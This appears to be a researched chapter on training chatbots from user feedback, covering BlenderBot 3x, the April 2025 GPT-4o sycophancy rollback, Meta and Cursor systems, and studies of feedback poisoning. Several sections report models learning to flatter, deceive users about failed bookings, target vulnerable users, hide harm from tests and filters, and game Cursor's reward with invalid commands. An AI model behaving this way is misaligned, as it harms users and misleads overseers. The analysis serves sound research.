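For BlenderBot 3x, the researchers started again from OPT-175B and trained it on BlenderBot 3's original tasks and the deployment data. They used the reward model and the retrained safety classifier to label the bot's messages. They also discarded apparently good replies from conversations with people who had written unsafe messages, an idea they took from Ju and colleagues. They based this filter on how people behaved in conversation, not on whether their ratings were honest.

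Meta's researchers trained the chatbot for three rounds with the Cringe loss. In the second round, they added the rules for repetition and punctuation and used only labels with a probability above 80%. To test the chatbot, they had each version write replies in 213 of the site's conversations that they had not used to train the reward model, and crowdworkers judged the replies.

| Crowdworkers' judgement | BlenderBot 3 | After one round | After two rounds | BlenderBot 3x |
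|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ignores the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Other fault | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, a drop too large to be chance, even with only 213 conversations. But the reward model was trained to predict crowdworkers' opinions, so BlenderBot 3x had an advantage in a test that crowdworkers judged.

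The trial on the public site was more independent. The researchers ran both versions there and collected 957 conversations. Both versions used the retrained safety classifier as a filter, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the model but not any benefit from the new filter.

| Share of messages users rated as | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Disliked | 1.63% | 1.40% |
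| – Inappropriate | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| – Off topic | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| – Nonsensical | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| – Repetitive | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| – Other | 0.29% | 0.26% |

Among the messages that users rated, the share they liked rose from about 57% to 71%. If the two versions had equal numbers of conversations of average length, each version sent about 5,800 messages. Likes would then have risen from about 120 to 200, while dislikes fell from about 95 to 80. The increase in likes is fairly convincing, but the smaller fall in dislikes could easily be due to chance.

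Users also called BlenderBot 3x nonsensical and repetitive more often than its predecessor, while crowdworkers did so less often. These differences amount to only a few messages. They could also reflect different tasks, since users had whole conversations with the new bot, while crowdworkers judged its replies in conversations that an earlier version had conducted.

### The claim of safer replies

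In their summary of the project, Xu and colleagues wrote that BlenderBot 3x produced "safer responses in challenging situations". The strongest results for such situations, including the 99.6%, came from the 3-billion-parameter chatbot with varied refusals. When they described the full-size model's training, they mentioned only labels from the reward model and the safety classifier, not varied refusals. That is closer to the method that had barely improved safety in the small chatbot.

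The crowdworkers' test does not fill this gap, because the researchers chose only conversations whose context was safe. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, which is encouraging, but in every 500 replies that means two instead of six or seven. These figures also come from ordinary conversations, not attempts to provoke the bot.

Visitors to the public site, who could be hostile, flagged 0.07% of BlenderBot 3x's messages as inappropriate, down from 0.15%. By the same estimate as before, that would be a drop from about nine messages to four. Users' flags are also a poor guide to safety, because people in adversarial conversations had underreported inappropriate replies even more than others had.

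BlenderBot 3x may well have been safer. The public also benefited from the new classifier, which the comparison between the models leaves out. But the researchers published no test of the full-size model in hostile conversations, so most of the evidence for the claim about challenging situations comes from a different chatbot.

### What the public contributed

The public's conversations were more useful than its ratings. In the experiments with the small chatbot, adding other dialogue datasets did not help, even though they also had good and bad examples and the researchers trained on them with the Cringe loss. The researchers thought those datasets were too different from conversations on the site.

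A newer base model did not bring the same improvement either. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on BlenderBot 3's original tasks. Crowdworkers rated 72.3% of the 30-billion-parameter version's replies as good and 75.8% of the 65-billion-parameter version's, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. Llama was smaller than OPT-175B, BlenderBot 3's base model, and its pre-training had not focused on dialogue, whereas OPT-175B's had included Reddit conversations.

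The full-size experiment still cannot separate the value of the public's conversations from that of the labels supplied by paid crowdworkers. The researchers did not train a version without those labels. They also did not repeat the comparison the laboratory had made with the LIGHT game, between equal amounts of data from the public and from crowdworkers.

### Learning from reactions

Pang and colleagues learned from users' next messages in the released conversations, without using ratings or paid labels. In one of their examples, the bot talks about noodles with cheese and asks what the user likes, and the user answers "Okk pizza". Under the rule that favours long replies, this short answer counts against the bot. When another user answers the bot's question about an orchestra's conductor with two enthusiastic sentences, the question counts as good.

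The bot became more popular but less friendly when a classifier chose replies likely to get a long answer, and more controversial when the classifier chose replies likely to get any answer at all. But Pang and colleagues checked only 200 replies for each method, and the increase in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, could be chance. The rise in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, is somewhat more convincing. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response produced the strongest change, reducing controversial replies from 34 to 17.

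The classifiers were not very good at predicting users' reactions. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, the one that predicted whether the user would answer with at least 20 words was right 76% of the time, and the one that predicted whether the user would answer at all was right 68% of the time. The researchers also tried to predict how much longer the conversation would last, which can depend on things other than the chatbot's replies, but they gave up because accuracy stayed below 60%.

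Choosing replies to get a response also made the bot ask more questions. About a third of the ordinary bot's replies asked for information, compared with almost half when the classifier favoured replies likely to get any answer. The share reached 60% when the classifier favoured replies likely to get an answer of at least five words that was not negative. Some of the extra questions were off topic, which suggests that the bot was sometimes prolonging the conversation rather than improving it.

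The benefits of these signals can be separated from the bad behaviour. When Pang and colleagues excluded replies that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the advantage of the 20-word method over ordinary replies grew from 12 to 15.9 points. For joyful responses, it grew from 9.5 to 16.8. A separate safety check could therefore make this feedback more useful, although they did not test a complete system with such a check.

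The researchers had first hoped to save money by having GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, choose the better reply. Its choices matched theirs only 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for crowdworkers, so they paid people to make the main comparisons, even though the method itself learned without paid labels.

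## What happened when later chatbots were trained on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed its own use of the feedback, not trolls. Meta and the coding company Cursor have had better results from training on users' behaviour, although their models also learned to win approval without giving better answers.

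### The flattering version of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI updated the model by fine-tuning it on good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

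The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI concluded in a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the frank answer wins. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the scores are

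frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65,

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69.

Training would now favour the flattering answer, although the main signal has not changed. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* described it as endorsing harmful statements.

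In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it treated the ratings as one of several causes and said memory had made the flattery worse in some cases. It gave no figures for each change's separate effect, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update had generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. This test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups had an advantage. BlenderBot 3x had a similar advantage when crowdworkers judged it.

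Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, they had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for flattery before future releases, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when an A/B test looked good.

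Meta's troll filters would probably not have caught this problem. If many honest users reward flattery, a classifier trained on their ratings does not flag it, as happened with the gaslight trolls. BlenderBot 3x had some protection because its reward model also learned from paid judgements, but paid judges can like flattery too.

### Users who are easy to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had studied a more harmful version of the problem. The researchers used language models to play users and rate replies, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on the ratings. Like the Cringe loss, the training method needed only replies labelled good or bad. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations with the retrained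 model and repeated the process.

They created about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In each setting, the simulated users had a weakness that the model could exploit.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | A booking that seemed to have worked | To report success after an error, or to steer the user away from booking |
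| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users easy to manipulate. The model learned to give sensible advice to most users and harmful encouragement to the vulnerable ones, whom it recognised from background details in the conversation. In the main experiment these details described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also occurred with less obvious clues.

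A simple calculation shows why training produces this split. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate harmful encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets −0.96. A model that gives each group what it rates highly gets 1. That is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone, but it can be enough for training to produce the split.

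The remedies had mixed results. The researchers first added standard safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy-like conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that looked harmful. This filter often helped, but none of its four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination, and the filter was worse at recognising this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline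 conversations that remained.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Typical test prompts are unlikely to include the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

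These experiments show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. The researchers wrote the incentives themselves, used no real users, and conceded that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic. The split between users is still relevant to BlenderBot 3, which kept notes about the people it talked to. A model trained on their ratings could have used such notes to adapt to each person's weaknesses, although nobody reported this. Paid judges are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about them.

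### Poisoned ratings

Trolls also remain a danger. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a user with no special access could plant false information in small open models through ordinary ratings. They informed major providers and called for cleaning feedback before training and for training methods that are harder to sway with malicious ratings. They did not test either defence, and commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine.

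### When complaints in chat logs help

Several groups have tried to train chatbots on what users write after a disappointing answer, using public logs of conversations with ChatGPT and other models. Like BlenderBot's deployment data, these logs contain feedback from ordinary users. But the researchers trained on a fixed collection of old conversations and tested the resulting models in the laboratory rather than releasing them to the public.

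*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* collected requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request and the complaint or from the request alone. It then trained each smaller model on 20,000 of these answers. The table gives the scores of one such model, Vicuna-7B, trained on requests from WildChat, a large log of conversations with ChatGPT. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users.

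| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped with the short questions but made the model worse on the long ones. The researchers suggested, as one explanation, that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Much of the benefit came from copying a stronger model, since its new answers improved WildBench scores even without the complaints.

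Like the user who praised replies to a jailbreak, other people in the same study often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. Messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed weak results from feedback to automatic judges that miss the improvement. They also measured how much detail a model needs in feedback to fix an answer. In a sample of answers with planted faults, a small model fixed 49.2% without feedback and 59.5% when told only that something was wrong. The share rose to 65.9% when the feedback identified the problem and to 80.8% when it explained the solution. A thumbs-down provides about as much information as telling the model only that something was wrong, so it is useful, but the model still has to find the problem and work out the solution.

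Even a sincere and detailed complaint may apply to only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan has given good feedback, but other people asking for pasta may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to check feedback from real conversations for this problem, and it classified only 47.9% as suitable for everyone. However, their experiments only involved revising single answers. They expected the benefits to carry over to training but did not test this.

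Jin and colleagues at Meta did train a model on such feedback, and tried to account for personal taste. For each user in WildChat, a language model summarized the person's preferences from earlier conversations. The researchers used these summaries when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer answers revised after a complaint. To test the trained model, they had an OpenAI model compare the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

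The original Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the trained model won 52.0%. A control version, trained on answers rewritten without the user's feedback, won 46.3%. About 14 points of the improvement therefore did not depend on the content of the feedback, and the other 6 probably did. Participants in a ten-person study preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time.

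The researchers kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Training improved the score by 23.4 points when they removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points when they didn't. Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten people. Having many users makes it harder for one person's habits, or one troll's, to dominate.

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* depends less on filtering. It discourages words in the model's reply that become less likely once the model is given the user's next message, so a message unrelated to the reply barely changes the model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. When it was trained instead on 14,000 random conversations, it reached 50.7, but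 its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The method can also adapt to one person. When a simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The researchers acknowledged that the method cannot distinguish good-faith signals from hostile ones, so a persistent troll could exploit this adaptability.

### Hearts and engagement at Meta

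Meta also trained a model on the heart emojis that people attached to replies from its assistant, Meta AI, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, whereas BlenderBot 3's users had liked 2.26% of its messages. But the assistant produced so many replies that the researchers could still build a training set of a million examples.

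Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the assistant. It then trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant's model, the reward model's average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether users would give a new version more hearts.

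For the main experiment, the researchers combined this reward model with two others trained on data from paid annotators, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). They set the weight for hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested each of the three versions on at least a million prompts from users of the assistant. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

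These are large relative increases in a rare event. If 100 in 100,000 replies received a heart before, 128 would receive one after a 28% increase. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Because people often left a heart at the end of a conversation, the model could also learn to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

In Han and colleagues' results, both versions trained on hearts scored lower for safety than the version trained without them, and the aggressive version lost more helpfulness than the moderate one. The researchers still wrote that they had increased hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. They considered the moderate version the better compromise.

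They also found that the reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the reward model's training data barely helped. They left adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. For BlenderBot 3x, Meta's researchers had tried to remove false ratings before training the reward model.

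A longer project relied less on signals from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models for AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Jason Weston, one of BlenderBot's researchers, co-wrote the paper. Meta developed 15 versions, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024.

Trained annotators supplied the main signal by comparing replies, many of which answered messages from real conversations. In each round they also marked mistaken refusals and stock phrases, faults that had made BlenderBot 3 dull. The researchers considered users' behaviour too noisy to be the main signal, even after extensive filtering. They tried five behavioural signals and kept two for choosing training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The second resembles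 the rule that had made BlenderBot's replies more controversial, but here annotators' preferences could offset any such effect.

Seven of the eight public updates increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The best results were increases of 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Over the project, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The tests do not separate the users' contribution from the annotators'. Engagement is also an incomplete measure of success, because a person may spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them.

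Nie and colleagues filtered conversations for privacy and safety, then removed near-duplicates. They also limited each character to 3% of the data, so that a few popular characters would not dominate.

### New versions within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its models much faster. Its Tab feature suggests the next change to a program, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab, which was handling more than 400 million requests a day at the time.

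In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making suggestions only when *p* is above 25%. This rewards it for staying silent when unsure, whereas BlenderBot 3 had to reply to every message.

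Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. A new model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they used the editor as much as before, they would have accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

The company later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

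Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Its training data at first left out attempts with invalid tool commands. The model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because these attempts could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating them as bad examples. Later, the model asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Staff noticed that it was editing less often and changed the reward.

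Programming is a favourable case for this kind of learning because a programmer who accepts bad code usually has to repair it. A visitor to BlenderBot's site lost nothing by giving a false rating. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may also not notice any harm for a long time.

### Speed and checks before release

The table compares the systems that companies tried on the public.

| System | Source of the signal | Time before it affects the public model | Checks before full release |
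|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3x | Users and paid crowdworkers | About ten months | Crowdworkers' judgements and a trial on the public site |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users, alongside other reward signals | Until the next major update; OpenAI made five in about a year | Automatic and safety tests, expert trials, small A/B test |
| Meta's assistant, trained on hearts | Users and paid annotators | One or two days for the reinforcement learning, plus data collection and testing | Helpfulness and safety scores, A/B test |
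| Meta's characters | Mainly trained annotators, then users | Eight updates in about nine months | Automatic and human evaluation |
| Composer | Programmers who use it | As little as five hours | Automatic tests for lost abilities |

All of these systems learn in batches, as BlenderBot did, but at Cursor a batch takes hours instead of months. A fast cycle lets a company replace a bad version quickly, but it leaves less time for people to try the model before the public does. In OpenAI's case, the first sign that something was wrong came from people, not automatic tests.

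The companies have disclosed more about how they use feedback than how they detect false ratings. OpenAI did not explain how it screens thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for abuse, and Cursor described no attempts by users to mislead its models. Meta's two reports give more detail on filtering, and in both the main safeguard is a second signal from paid annotators.
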